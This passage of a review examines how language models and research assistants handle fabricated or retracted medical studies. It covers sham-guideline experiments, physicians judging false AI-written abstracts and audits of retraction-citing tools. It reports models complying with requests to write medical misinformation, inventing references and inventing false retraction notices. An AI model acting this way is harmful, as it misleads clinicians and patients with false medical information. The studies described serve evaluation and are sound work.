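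The models failed most often on safety information, such as doses or warnings, where errors could do the most harm. They chose the sham in 56% of decisions when the alteration affected this information, but in only 11.9% when the sham was labeled as out of date. The models evidently responded far more reliably to an explicit label than to a change in medical content, so attaching a visible warning to a suspect paper may work better than asking an assistant to judge the paper from its text, although the experiment did not test such warnings.

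In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two excerpts as equivalent or as having no meaningful difference. This also suggests that most errors were failures to notice the alteration rather than misjudgements of it. The models' stated confidence averaged 0.75 out of 1 for correct choices and 0.65 for wrong ones, and the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-4.1. A developer could not safely use these scores to decide which answers need a human check.

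Accuracy ranged from 44.0% for Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct to 78.2% for DeepSeek Reasoner. The three models that reason at length before answering averaged 71.2%, compared with 57.4% for the other 18. This difference is encouraging but uncertain, because it rests on only three reasoning models and the paper gives two p-values for it, one below 0.001 and one of 0.054. Even DeepSeek Reasoner chose the genuine version less than half the time when the sham lacked a warning or gave a wrong dose.

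The task was artificial, which made it harder in some ways and easier in others. The models could not search for the original guideline, which would have exposed many of the shams, and they had to choose an excerpt. In 8.5% of the failures, the model wrote that neither excerpt answered the question and then picked one anyway. On the other hand, every sham appeared beside its genuine counterpart, so a careful comparison would have revealed the difference, whereas a fabricated trial has no genuine version to compare it with.

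### Warning prompts and newer models

Instructions can make models less likely to repeat invented claims. In an earlier Mount Sinai experiment, described in Medical Economics (2025), researchers gave six models 300 simulated cases that included invented diseases, laboratory values or clinical signs. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the inventions in up to 83% of cases. A short cautionary prompt lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem. The *Lancet Digital Health* results also suggest that prompting has limits, since those models accepted nearly half of the false recommendations in discharge notes even though they had been instructed to look for errors.

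Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models accept false medical claims. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models often comply with illogical medical requests, including requests to write misinformation, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw. A model may therefore score well on a medical examination and still pass on a false claim that it could have corrected if asked about it directly.

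*New Model, Old Risks* repeated the invented-detail test on GPT-5 and found that this newer model also adopted or elaborated on fabricated details. The sham-guideline preprint, posted in February 2026, included several models from 2025, among them DeepSeek-V3.2. Developers have since released stronger models. Because large models did better in one experiment and reasoning models did better in the other, current systems probably make fewer of these errors than the averages suggest, but their error rates can't be determined from these results. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, recommends treating figures from superseded models as evidence of how such systems can fail, not as current error rates for particular products.

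### Doctors reading false abstracts

A clinician may still catch a false finding that the model passes on. A study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* tested this with 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports that each physician read four medical abstracts that GPT-5 wrote in Thinking mode and said whether they would act on each. Half of the abstracts were accurate, and half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations.

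| | Would act | Would not act |
|---|---|---|
| True abstracts (40) | 31 | 9 |
| False abstracts (40) | 23 | 17 |

The physicians would have acted on 57.5% of the false abstracts and turned down 22.5% of the true ones. As a screen for false abstracts, they therefore had a sensitivity of 42.5% (17/40) and a specificity of 77.5% (31/40). Yesil's account reverses the two terms because it counts acting on a true abstract as the positive result.

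These numbers are very uncertain. With 40 false abstracts, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 29% to 58%. This interval is probably too narrow, because each physician rated four abstracts and a cautious physician may have rejected several. The odds of acting were 2.55 times as high for a true abstract as for a false one, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 6.73, so the physicians may have had a moderate ability to tell the two apart, or none. Yesil writes that they fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones, which understates the gap between 58% and 78%.

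Physicians may also decline to act on an abstract without detecting that it is false, because the treatment is unavailable or because they think one abstract is never enough to change practice. They refused nine true abstracts for such reasons or because they misjudged them. Some of the 17 refusals of false abstracts probably had the same causes, so the physicians probably recognised fewer than 17 as false.

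The physicians gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88), precision, structure and grammar. They were more likely to act on abstracts they rated as accurate, precise and well structured. Yesil takes this to mean that persuasive writing drove their decisions. That may be right, but the ratings cannot establish it, because a physician who had already decided to trust an abstract might have given it higher marks for that reason. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the writing quality while keeping the claim the same.

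A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that false output from a model affects doctors' reasoning. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers put clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions for one group and gave the other group error-free suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because the physicians were assigned to groups at random, the errors probably caused the difference.

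All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so training did not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the bias. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* also studied automation bias.

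Less experienced doctors may also be fooled by an invented disease, as chatbots were by bixonimania. Researchers at Lille University Hospital in France studied how doctors respond when a language model suggests a plausible but nonexistent diagnosis. Yamashita (2026) reports in ITmedia NEWS (in Japanese) that 44% of the residents, doctors still in specialist training, trusted the invented name.

### Relying on the model or the reader as the screen

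None of these experiments tested a fabricated study in a working assistant. The researchers gave the false material directly to the model or the doctor, so the results don't account for the chance that a search would have missed it. They also don't show what a model would do if the search returned one fabricated trial along with four genuine ones that contradict it. The model might discount the odd result, mention the disagreement, or combine all five into a misleading average. Audits with retracted papers, such as *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), do test complete tools, but a retraction does not prove that a paper's data were invented.

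Researchers could close this gap by adding trial reports with invented data to a private copy of an assistant's index. They could then compare the assistant's answers to clinical questions with and without those reports. If they also included genuine trials with equally surprising results, they could measure false alarms, which the large model experiments did not.

Until someone does this, the evidence is against using the model's unaided judgement as the main screen. Models missed many false statements that contradicted ordinary medical knowledge, and a plausible invented result would give them fewer clues. They did much better on guidelines labelled as out of date, which suggests they would be more useful for acting on warnings from some other check.

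The case for relying on clinicians is no stronger. The German physicians had whole abstracts to read and would still have acted on 23 of 40 false ones. An assistant's user may see only a sentence about each study, with a citation that makes it look well supported. A clinician can open the paper and check it for problems, but people use these tools largely to avoid reading every paper.

Having both a model and a doctor check claims would stop more false ones than using either alone, though perhaps not many more. If a model accepted 47% of false claims and a doctor then accepted 57.5% of those, about 27% would get past both. The two rates come from different tasks, and the calculation assumes that the model and the doctor make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to accept the same fluent, authoritative text, as they may, more than 27% would get through. A second check helps most when it relies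 on something other than the wording, such as the trial's registration record or the arithmetic in its tables.

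## Audits of assistants: do they cite retracted papers?

Checking whether an assistant cites retracted papers is the easiest test of its sources, because software can look up a retraction without judging the paper's contents. An assistant that fails this test is unlikely to catch a fabricated study that hasn't been retracted. Passing is only weak evidence that it can catch one, since a lookup alone is enough to pass.

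### Fifteen retracted papers and ten tools

Sebastian Labenbacher and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz in Austria published the broadest audit, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, in May 2026. Between June and September 2025 they tested the free versions of six general tools and three built for research, and analysed OpenEvidence separately. They took 15 retracted papers from Retraction Watch, which keeps a large public database of retractions. Ten were the most cited on its list, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on autism and a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The other five were those retracted closest to 23 May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical.

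The team asked five questions about each paper. The first two gave only keywords and asked for an overview of publications on the topic and for relevant articles. The third gave the paper's title and authors and asked for a summary. The fourth asked whether the paper was retracted, and the fifth asked why. The team asked each tool every question twice, and two researchers marked the answers right or wrong. They marked an answer wrong if it called the paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction. A tool handled a paper correctly only if it got all five questions right.

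| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) | Questions where a repeat changed the mark (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

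The general tools handled 36 of 90 papers correctly, and the research tools handled none of 45. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the strict scoring contributes to it. A tool that reads only its own stored papers cannot answer the last two questions, because a paper's text does not normally record what happened to it later. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools relied on databases that were rarely synchronised with PubMed and similar sources.

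The overview figures matter more for clinicians, who usually ask about a treatment rather than a particular paper. Here the tools presented the retracted paper without a warning in 13% to 53% of cases. The two groups were closer together on this measure, and Claude and Perplexity omitted the warning as often as ScienceOS and Consensus. With only 15 papers, the ranking of individual tools is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 38% for Copilot, the best tool, and about 30% to 75% for SciSpace, the worst. ChatGPT may also have had a small advantage, because ChatGPT 4 generated the keywords.

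OpenEvidence covers only health care, so the team could test it on just some of the papers. The published article gives no figures for it, but describes it as strong in topic overviews and poor at identifying retracted articles. The preprint of the audit reports that all five answers were correct for 2 of 13 papers (15%), with a wide confidence interval of about 4% to 42%. Removing retracted papers from OpenEvidence's index would explain both results, since it would then neither cite them nor have a record of their status. Both results would be explained equally well if OpenEvidence ranked other papers higher. A clinician would want to know which explanation is correct, because only removal from the index would protect against the next retracted paper.

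The same ambiguity affects every tool's overview score, because a tool earned the mark whenever the retracted paper was absent, whether it had filtered the paper out, had an incomplete database or found something more relevant. Labenbacher and colleagues later added a control group of unretracted papers to see how often the tools could find a given paper from keywords. The tools found these in up to 90% of cases, which suggests that the best of them could usually find an unretracted paper. However, the team ran this check on newer versions of the tools, so it cannot show how many of the earlier omissions were due to filtering.

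Retraction is also an imperfect stand-in for fabrication. One of the ten most cited papers was the 2013 report of PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. The journal retracted it in 2018 because of problems with the randomisation and published a reanalysis with similar results. An assistant that cites the original report without a warning is citing an outdated analysis of a real trial.

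### Adding retraction data to a search tool

MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a June 2025 test of four research tools, with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. None of the tools mentioned a retraction.

Consensus then began to use retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. Its cofounder Christian Salem told MIT Technology Review that "until recently, we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine". When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited 5 of the 21 papers (24%), down from 86%.

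The Graz audit found that Consensus gives unstable answers, so some papers might have dropped out by chance. But chance would also have added some, and it is unlikely to explain a net loss of 13, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is less certain. The magazine reported no August results for the other three tools. It used the same 21 papers both times, and a new set would have better tested whether the repair worked generally. The five remaining papers may have been missing from the retraction data, or the software may have failed to match them. The Graz team used a July 2025 version of Consensus, so the tool's poor result in that audit may predate the repair.

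The 21 papers came from an earlier experiment by Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and his colleagues, who asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on the papers. ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

*Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, examines how a publisher's retraction warning can fail to reach the user. Librarians there searched three tools for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. PubMed and the publisher's website displayed prominent red warnings, but SciSpace offered what seemed to be a stored copy of the original PDF. When the librarians asked SciSpace's chat function about a retraction, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

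The other two tools came closer to warning the reader. Neither mentioned the retraction, but Consensus linked to the publisher's page, which had a warning, and Elicit linked to a PDF with a retraction watermark on every page. Readers would have seen these warnings only if they opened the links. The test used a single paper, so it shows how the failure can happen but not how often it does.

A tool may look better than it is when tested on a famous retraction. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay tried several tools on a *Nature Communications* paper that critics had discussed at length on websites and in journals. Elicit and Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction. SciSpace, Undermind, scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction, and Scopus AI left the paper out without explanation.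 Tay wondered whether the test was too easy, since a tool could have learned of the retraction from the many articles about it. Ai2 ScholarQA's results support his suspicion, because it flagged the famous paper but cited 17 of the 21 imaging papers without a warning, although its software may have changed between the two tests.

### What models can recall without a search

An assistant that does not look up whether a paper has been retracted depends on what its language model learned in training. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested this knowledge in three models that had no internet access. He chose 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked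 whether the paper had been retracted.

When asked whether retracted papers had been retracted, GPT OSS 120B answered no for 82% of them, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B for 88%. Thelwall chose conditions that favoured the models, so they would probably do worse on obscure papers. Correct answers often included wrong details. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to data fabrication and poor reproducibility, but the journal's notice cited misreported materials, measurements and data processing.

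Combining the models would not have helped much, because they tended to recognise the same papers. Together, the three models identified only 36 of the 161 papers (22%). The reason given in many wrong answers was that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, which suggests that the models searched the abstract for a notice and did not draw on anything they had learned.

The models did much better when papers were labelled as retracted. Thelwall had accidentally included three retracted papers among his comparison papers, all with titles that began with "RETRACTED". Given the full text, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. An explicit label also worked in the sham-guideline experiment, so a developer could attach the retraction notice to the passage before the model reads it.

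Training data may explain some of the gaps in recall. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 papers that journals retracted before December 2022 in peS2o, a large collection of academic papers for training language models. It estimated that peS2o held about 12,229 of them, roughly one in three. A model that trains on such a paper learns its claims, but it can connect them with the retraction only if it also trains on the notice or a discussion of it. The estimate does not show whether Thelwall's three models trained on peS2o.

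A model may not mention a retraction when the user asks about something else. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The researchers did not ask whether the papers had been retracted, and a clinician using an assistant is unlikely to ask either.

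### Warnings on the wrong papers

An audit also has to include sound papers to measure false alarms. Thelwall gave his three models 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals. They falsely reported a retraction 55 times when given the full text and 28 times when given only the title and abstract.

These numbers are reassuring but less precise than they look. Nearly half of the full-text answers were missing or in the wrong format, so the 55 errors came from about 49,000 usable answers, a rate of 0.11%. DeepSeek R1 made none of these errors. GPT OSS made 40, and some of the false claims came with invented retraction notices that included a journal name and a detailed account of plagiarism that had not occurred.

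Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports a much higher false-alarm rate. Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and his colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which ones were retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions on record, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers as retracted.

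The fourfold difference suggests that the chatbots relied partly on Boldt's reputation. Thelwall's prompts left out authors' names and drew on ordinary articles, so his models had no such cue. Treating "not retracted" as "sound" also has a weakness, because some of Boldt's unretracted papers may deserve suspicion given his record. A warning about that would be useful, but these chatbots falsely stated that a journal had retracted the papers.

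The answers were also unstable. When Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, using both the original prompt and a shorter one, some now described papers as "worth double-checking" or "likely" retracted. Metze considered this hedging useless in practice because the user still has to look up each paper.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested whether chatbots cite retracted papers and whether they warn of the retraction. They gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and recognised the retraction in about 46 of those cases. Grok 3 did so 69 times and recognised the retraction in 32. Neither ChatGPT-4o nor Grok 3 labelled any of 20 unretracted comparison papers as retracted.

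The questions were so specific that the retracted paper was usually the right answer, which means the 74 citations are not errors in themselves. The error was failing to warn that a paper had been retracted, which happened in roughly 38% of ChatGPT's uses of retracted papers and 54% of Grok's. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, so an audit that counted only retracted citations would have ranked it first, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

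### Real references and trustworthy ones

OpenEvidence has a much better record on fabricated references. Lotan and colleagues checked 4,979 of its citations and found no confirmed fabrications, so the true rate is probably below about 0.06%, at least for questions like theirs. They found attribution errors in only three abstracts. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies up to January 2026, also concluded that the tool avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources that it cited accurately.

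None of this contradicts the 2 of 13 in the Graz audit, because the two audits measured different things. A retracted paper keeps its title, its authors and usually its PubMed record, so Lotan and colleagues would have counted it as a real reference. They would also have counted a fabricated study that had not been retracted. They state that they did not assess whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims. *Citation integrity in the AI era*, a review of the evidence for medical journals, calls a reference's existence and accurate publication details "necessary but insufficient safeguards".

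Ordinary software could still match the 4,979 citations against a database of retractions, which would directly estimate how often OpenEvidence cites retracted papers in everyday use. The audits of retracted papers can't provide that figure, because the researchers wrote questions to match papers they already knew were retracted. SciSpace included a retracted paper in 8 of 15 overviews for such questions, but this doesn't mean that half of its answers to clinicians contain one, because most clinical questions have few or no closely related retracted papers.

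*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that could be used for either kind of audit:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (citations that support a claim)

If an answer has no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. An answer with five supporting citations, one of them retracted and unflagged, scores 0.8. Citing a retracted paper to explain its history does not lower the score, which is fairer than counting every mention. Nearly every tool would score close to 1 on ordinary questions, so the paper recommends concentrating on contested topics and those prone to fraud. The score still has the weakness seen with DeepSeek, because a list of invented references contains no retracted papers and would score 1.

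### Whether the failures persist in late 2026

Most of these results are for tools from 2025, mainly the free versions. Paid versions may search more thoroughly, and every company has since replaced its models. OpenEvidence changes continuously, and the systematic review notes that this makes evaluations of it hard to compare.

There is little evidence on newer versions. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* mainly examined whether a later version of ChatGPT gave real and accurate references, and could not verify 15 of 45 as PubMed-indexed articles. It does not show how the model would treat a real paper with a retraction notice.

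In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal report that ChatGPT twice recommended retracted papers to them. When they asked for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, it recommended a paper by the former Cornell food researcher Brian Wansink that the journal had retracted in 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on how the molecule TIGIT regulates the immune response, it recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data.

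The second case is more worrying because the retraction was over two years old and concerned false data, and the user had explicitly asked for something trustworthy. Two questions are too few to give a failure rate, and the authors do not say how many others they tried or whether ChatGPT searched the web. The two cases do show that the problem still existed in late 2026.

A more useful audit would ask current free and paid versions ordinary clinical questions on topics that have both a retracted trial and sound ones. It would match each retracted paper with an unretracted one from the same journal and year, as Yao and colleagues did for 20 of theirs. If a tool found the sound papers far more often than the retracted ones, that would be evidence that it filters out retracted papers rather than missing them by chance. Asking each question several times would show whether the filtering is consistent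 or the results vary as they did with Consensus and Perplexity. Recording the date and version would let others repeat the test after an update.

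## What retraction records catch, what they miss and how late they are

An assistant could avoid most of the failures in these audits by checking each paper against a public list of retractions before citing it. The lists are free, and the check takes one lookup per paper. Its protection depends on how reliably retractions reach the lists and how many fabricated studies journals retract.

### From the journal's notice to the assistant

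A retraction starts with a notice, which the journal normally publishes as a short item with its own DOI (digital object identifier), the permanent code that identifies a publication online. The publisher then registers the notice with Crossref, the main organisation that registers DOIs for scholarly publishers. According to Crossref's blog post about its retraction data, the notice's record has an "update-to" field with the affected paper's DOI, the date and the type of update. PubMed keeps its own records, with separate entries for the paper and the notice, as in the breast cancer case from MSK Library.

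Retraction Watch collects retractions independently, so its database can include ones that publishers never registered. Its staff find retractions in PubMed, on publishers' websites and elsewhere, and check each one by hand. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) points out that the database may also hold records of papers that a publisher has removed from public view.

Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023. According to The Publication Plan's *Crossref's acquisition of the Retraction Watch database* (2024), Crossref's own dataset then contained just over 14,000 retracted articles and Retraction Watch's about 43,000. The combined list came to around 50,000, so a tool that relied only on Crossref's own dataset would have missed roughly seven in ten of them. Crossref now supplies both sets through one free service and updates the Retraction Watch file on working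 days.

To use the list, a developer first converts all DOIs to the same format, because some sources write them as web links or in capitals. The developer then compares the list with the assistant's index or with the papers cited in a finished answer. Papers without a DOI have to be matched by PubMed number or title, and titles are less reliable. When *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* matched retracted papers to a text collection by title and year, the first quality control failed, with a score of 25 out of 30.

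The software must also check the type of notice, because the Retraction Watch database includes expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only received corrections or expressions of concern, according to a message to its users (Portenoy, 2024, *Retractions data update*). OpenAlex has since fixed the error, but any assistant that copied those labels would have rejected papers that no journal had retracted.

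### Where the notice gets lost

*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*, published in June 2024 by the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, gives recommendations for making retractions visible to readers and software. It asks publishers to add "RETRACTED:" to the title of a retracted paper, with the colon to distinguish the label from an ordinary title that begins with "Retracted". It also asks them to watermark the PDF, link the paper and the retraction notice in both directions, make the notice free to read, and send machine-readable notification to the databases and archives that received the original. It specifies 23 metadata elements for the retracted paper and 20 for the notice.

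Changing the title is probably the most useful of these steps for an assistant, because the software usually passes the title to its language model along with the text. Thelwall's models usually recognised retractions labelled this way. However, the recommendations are voluntary, and NISO describes practices that defeat a DOI lookup. Some publishers give the retraction notice the same DOI as the paper, and some delete the paper's metadata record instead of updating it.

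Copies of a retracted paper are harder to flag. NISO asks publishers only to consider notifying preprint servers and repositories, and acknowledges that publishers may not know where all the copies are. A preprint usually has its own DOI, so a lookup on that DOI may not show that a journal has retracted the published version. To catch the retraction, the assistant's software would need a record linking the two versions. Files that a tool saved before the retraction also lack the watermark, as with SciSpace's copy of the breast cancer paper. A developer who rebuilds an index every six months can catch new retractions between rebuilds only by checking the index against the current list.

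Retraction notices are also often missing from the text that models learn from. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* examined 145 retracted papers in the peS2o training collection and, for 115 of them (79%), found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

A filter that looks only for retractions misses weaker warnings, such as expressions of concern. Under NISO's recommendations, a paper with an expression of concern generally keeps its original title and an unmarked PDF. Some publishers use these notices while they investigate, and others leave them in place permanently. They can outnumber retractions. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance in publications* counts 270 expressions of concern and 64 retractions for the IHU-Méditerranée Infection, a research institute in Marseille. The investigation concerns ethics approval,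 so the notices do not imply that anyone invented data, but a clinician would still want to know about them.

### How far the databases disagree

Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch and two large subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science. For 10,512 of the 49,924 publications on the combined list (21%), the databases that covered the item had conflicting records of whether it was retracted. Scopus lacked the retraction label for 32% of the items it covered, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%. The Crossref figure is hard to reconcile with the 14,000 retractions in Crossref's own dataset that year, so the two counts probably used different rules.

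Some of the disagreement is harmless. Schneider and colleagues examined 201 items by hand and found 115 retracted papers and 59 retraction notices. An assistant has little reason to cite a notice, so the 21% figure probably overstates the risk to clinicians. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* later compared 11 databases and also found low agreement.

A tool can import nearly all known retractions from existing databases. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* sampled 400 papers at random from 52,975 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex contained 397 of them and labelled 392 of those (99%) as retracted. OpenAlex uses Retraction Watch data, so this result doesn't independently confirm that the list of known retractions is complete. But it does show that developers who combine good sources can largely solve the problem of missing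 labels, at least for older retractions.

### How long journals take

The developer cannot control how long a journal takes to retract a paper. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, assembled 1,330 retracted randomised trials. The median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, but a quarter took more than seven years. These figures leave out fabricated trials that journals had not retracted by November 2024, so the typical delay for fabricated trials is longer, and some will never be retracted.

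*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* tracked complaints about 891 suspect papers in 206 journals, which Ben Mol and his colleagues sent to editors and publishers between November 2017 and April 2024. By the end of that period, the journals had decided 263 cases. They retracted 152 papers, 87 of them for false data, and issued 75 expressions of concern and 6 corrections. In 30 cases they found no need to act.

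The median time to a decision was 38 months, and only 13% of cases reached one within a year. The median is an estimate that accounts for how long the undecided cases had been waiting. Papers reported earlier were more likely to have been retracted. Journals had retracted 34 of the 62 papers first reported in 2020, compared with 39 of the 351 first reported in 2022, but 16 of the 2020 cases were still undecided.

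The team had chosen these papers because they looked suspect, and some of the undecided ones may turn out to be sound. But the differences between publishers suggest that difficult cases are not the only cause of the delay. Karger decided seven of nine cases, with a median time of 7 months, while Elsevier decided 61 of 204, with a median of 42 months.

Retraction lists also depend on where a few determined critics look. In a rapid response to Xu and colleagues in The BMJ, Mol wrote that he, with help from students, had flagged more than 100 of the 1,330 retracted trials. A specialty may have few retractions because no one is checking its trials as he did. An assistant that filters out retracted papers would then appear to work equally well in every field while protecting some much better than others.

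### The 172 trials from one research group

The clearest evidence about what retraction records catch comes from Andrew Grey, Alison Avenell and Mark Bolland, who investigated 172 clinical trials that a single research group had published between 2011 and 2019. In July 2019 they reported their concerns to all 65 journals and 20 publishers at the same time. The concerns were similar for all the trials, so differences in the strength of the evidence or the starting date can't easily explain why some journals acted and others did not.

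The three researchers wrote in their letter to The BMJ that random allocation could not have produced the treatment groups the papers described, and that the numbers of participants who withdrew followed an implausible pattern. Papers often gave inconsistent figures for how many people had taken part. Many also gave trial locations and participant ages that differed from those in their registration documents.

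More than five years later, journals had retracted 22 of the 157 trials covered by Web of Science, or 14%. The letter also counts how often systematic reviews, clinical guidelines and consensus statements had cited them:

| | Trials | Citations in reviews, guidelines and consensus statements |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 22 | 289 |
| Not retracted | 135 | 1,989 |

A retraction filter that had known about all 22 retractions from the start would still have missed 87% of these citations (1,989 of 2,278). The unretracted trials had slightly more citations each than the retracted ones (14.7 on average, against 13.1), so journals did not retract the most influential trials first.

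Some journals issued warnings short of retraction, but software would have had trouble finding them. Grey reports in *Publishers' responses to integrity concerns are inadequate* that Springer Nature issued "editors notes" and Thieme issued "notes of concern", none of which appeared in PubMed. During the delay after the complaint, someone made wholesale changes to the trials' registration documents, so a person who checks a paper against its registration today may find fewer discrepancies than the investigators did.

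In *Correcting academic publications*, Avenell, Grey and Bolland attribute such delays partly to publishers' fear of legal action and to their focus on whether an author committed misconduct, when readers need to know whether the paper is reliable. Short staffing is another cause. One publisher's website listed 30 integrity staff for 3,000 journals in 2024. In another case, the three researchers sent 535 emails about 300 papers and received replies to 35% of the emails.

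This evidence comes from the people who made the complaints, and serious concerns do not prove that all 172 trials were fabricated. The 14% figure covers one research group's papers and might not hold for other groups. In Mol's much larger set, journals had retracted 112 of the 529 flagged randomised trials (21%). Both figures concern trials that experts had investigated and reported in detail. Journals must have retracted a smaller share of the fabricated trials that nobody has reported.

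### Retracted trials inside meta-analyses

A retracted result can also reach an assistant through a meta-analysis, as Elgazzar's ivermectin figures could have. In the VITALITY project, Xu and colleagues measured how common this is. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for papers that cited any of 1,330 retracted trials and found 82,398 citations. Reviewers had pooled 312 of the trials (23.5%) in 847 systematic reviews.

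The team then recalculated the meta-analyses in these reviews from the published figures. It reproduced the original results of 3,902 almost exactly, then reran these with the same methods but without the retracted trials. The percentages below allow for the fact that one trial or review can contribute to many meta-analyses.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
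|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

Most pooled results therefore survived, but those based on few trials were the most fragile. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of 10 studies as for one of 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), which matters for an assistant because clinicians often ask about side effects.

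False data cannot explain all of these changes. In his letter, Mol noted that a 16% change in significance might be expected simply from having fewer trials. The team did not remove sound trials of similar size for comparison. However, significance changed about equally often after retractions for data problems (15.7%) and retractions for other reasons (16.0%), as one would expect if much of the change came from losing any trial at all. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses that the team first identified, every trial had been retracted, so removal left no evidence. Xu and colleagues counted these as changes in both direction and significance, so they may account for many of the 218 meta-analyses in that category.

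They then found 157 guideline documents that drew on 68 reviews with substantially changed results. This figure is best read as the number of documents exposed to a distorted review, since not all of them gave wrong advice. For example, one guideline on nausea after surgery cited a 2006 review that compared the drugs droperidol and granisetron. Removing the retracted trials left 3 of the 19 trials and moved the risk ratio for nausea from 1.36 to 0.94, which reversed the apparent advantage of granisetron, but the guideline had not used that result.

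Reviewers could have avoided part of the problem by checking retraction records, since 324 of the 847 reviews (38%) came out after the journal had retracted at least one of their trials. The other 62% were published before any of the retractions, and most of the affected reviews were never corrected. A smaller study by CRESS, a French research centre, examined 50 reviews in leading general medical journals and recalculated 166 meta-analyses. Statistical significance changed in 18 of the meta-analyses (11%), and 13 of the reviews appeared after the retraction, according to the drug bulletin Prescrire. Even careful reviewers are affected, since Cochrane groups had produced 36 of the 50 reviews.

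Ordinary papers also keep retracted claims in circulation. Of the 397 retracted papers found in OpenAlex, 212 (53%) were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. According to Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction.

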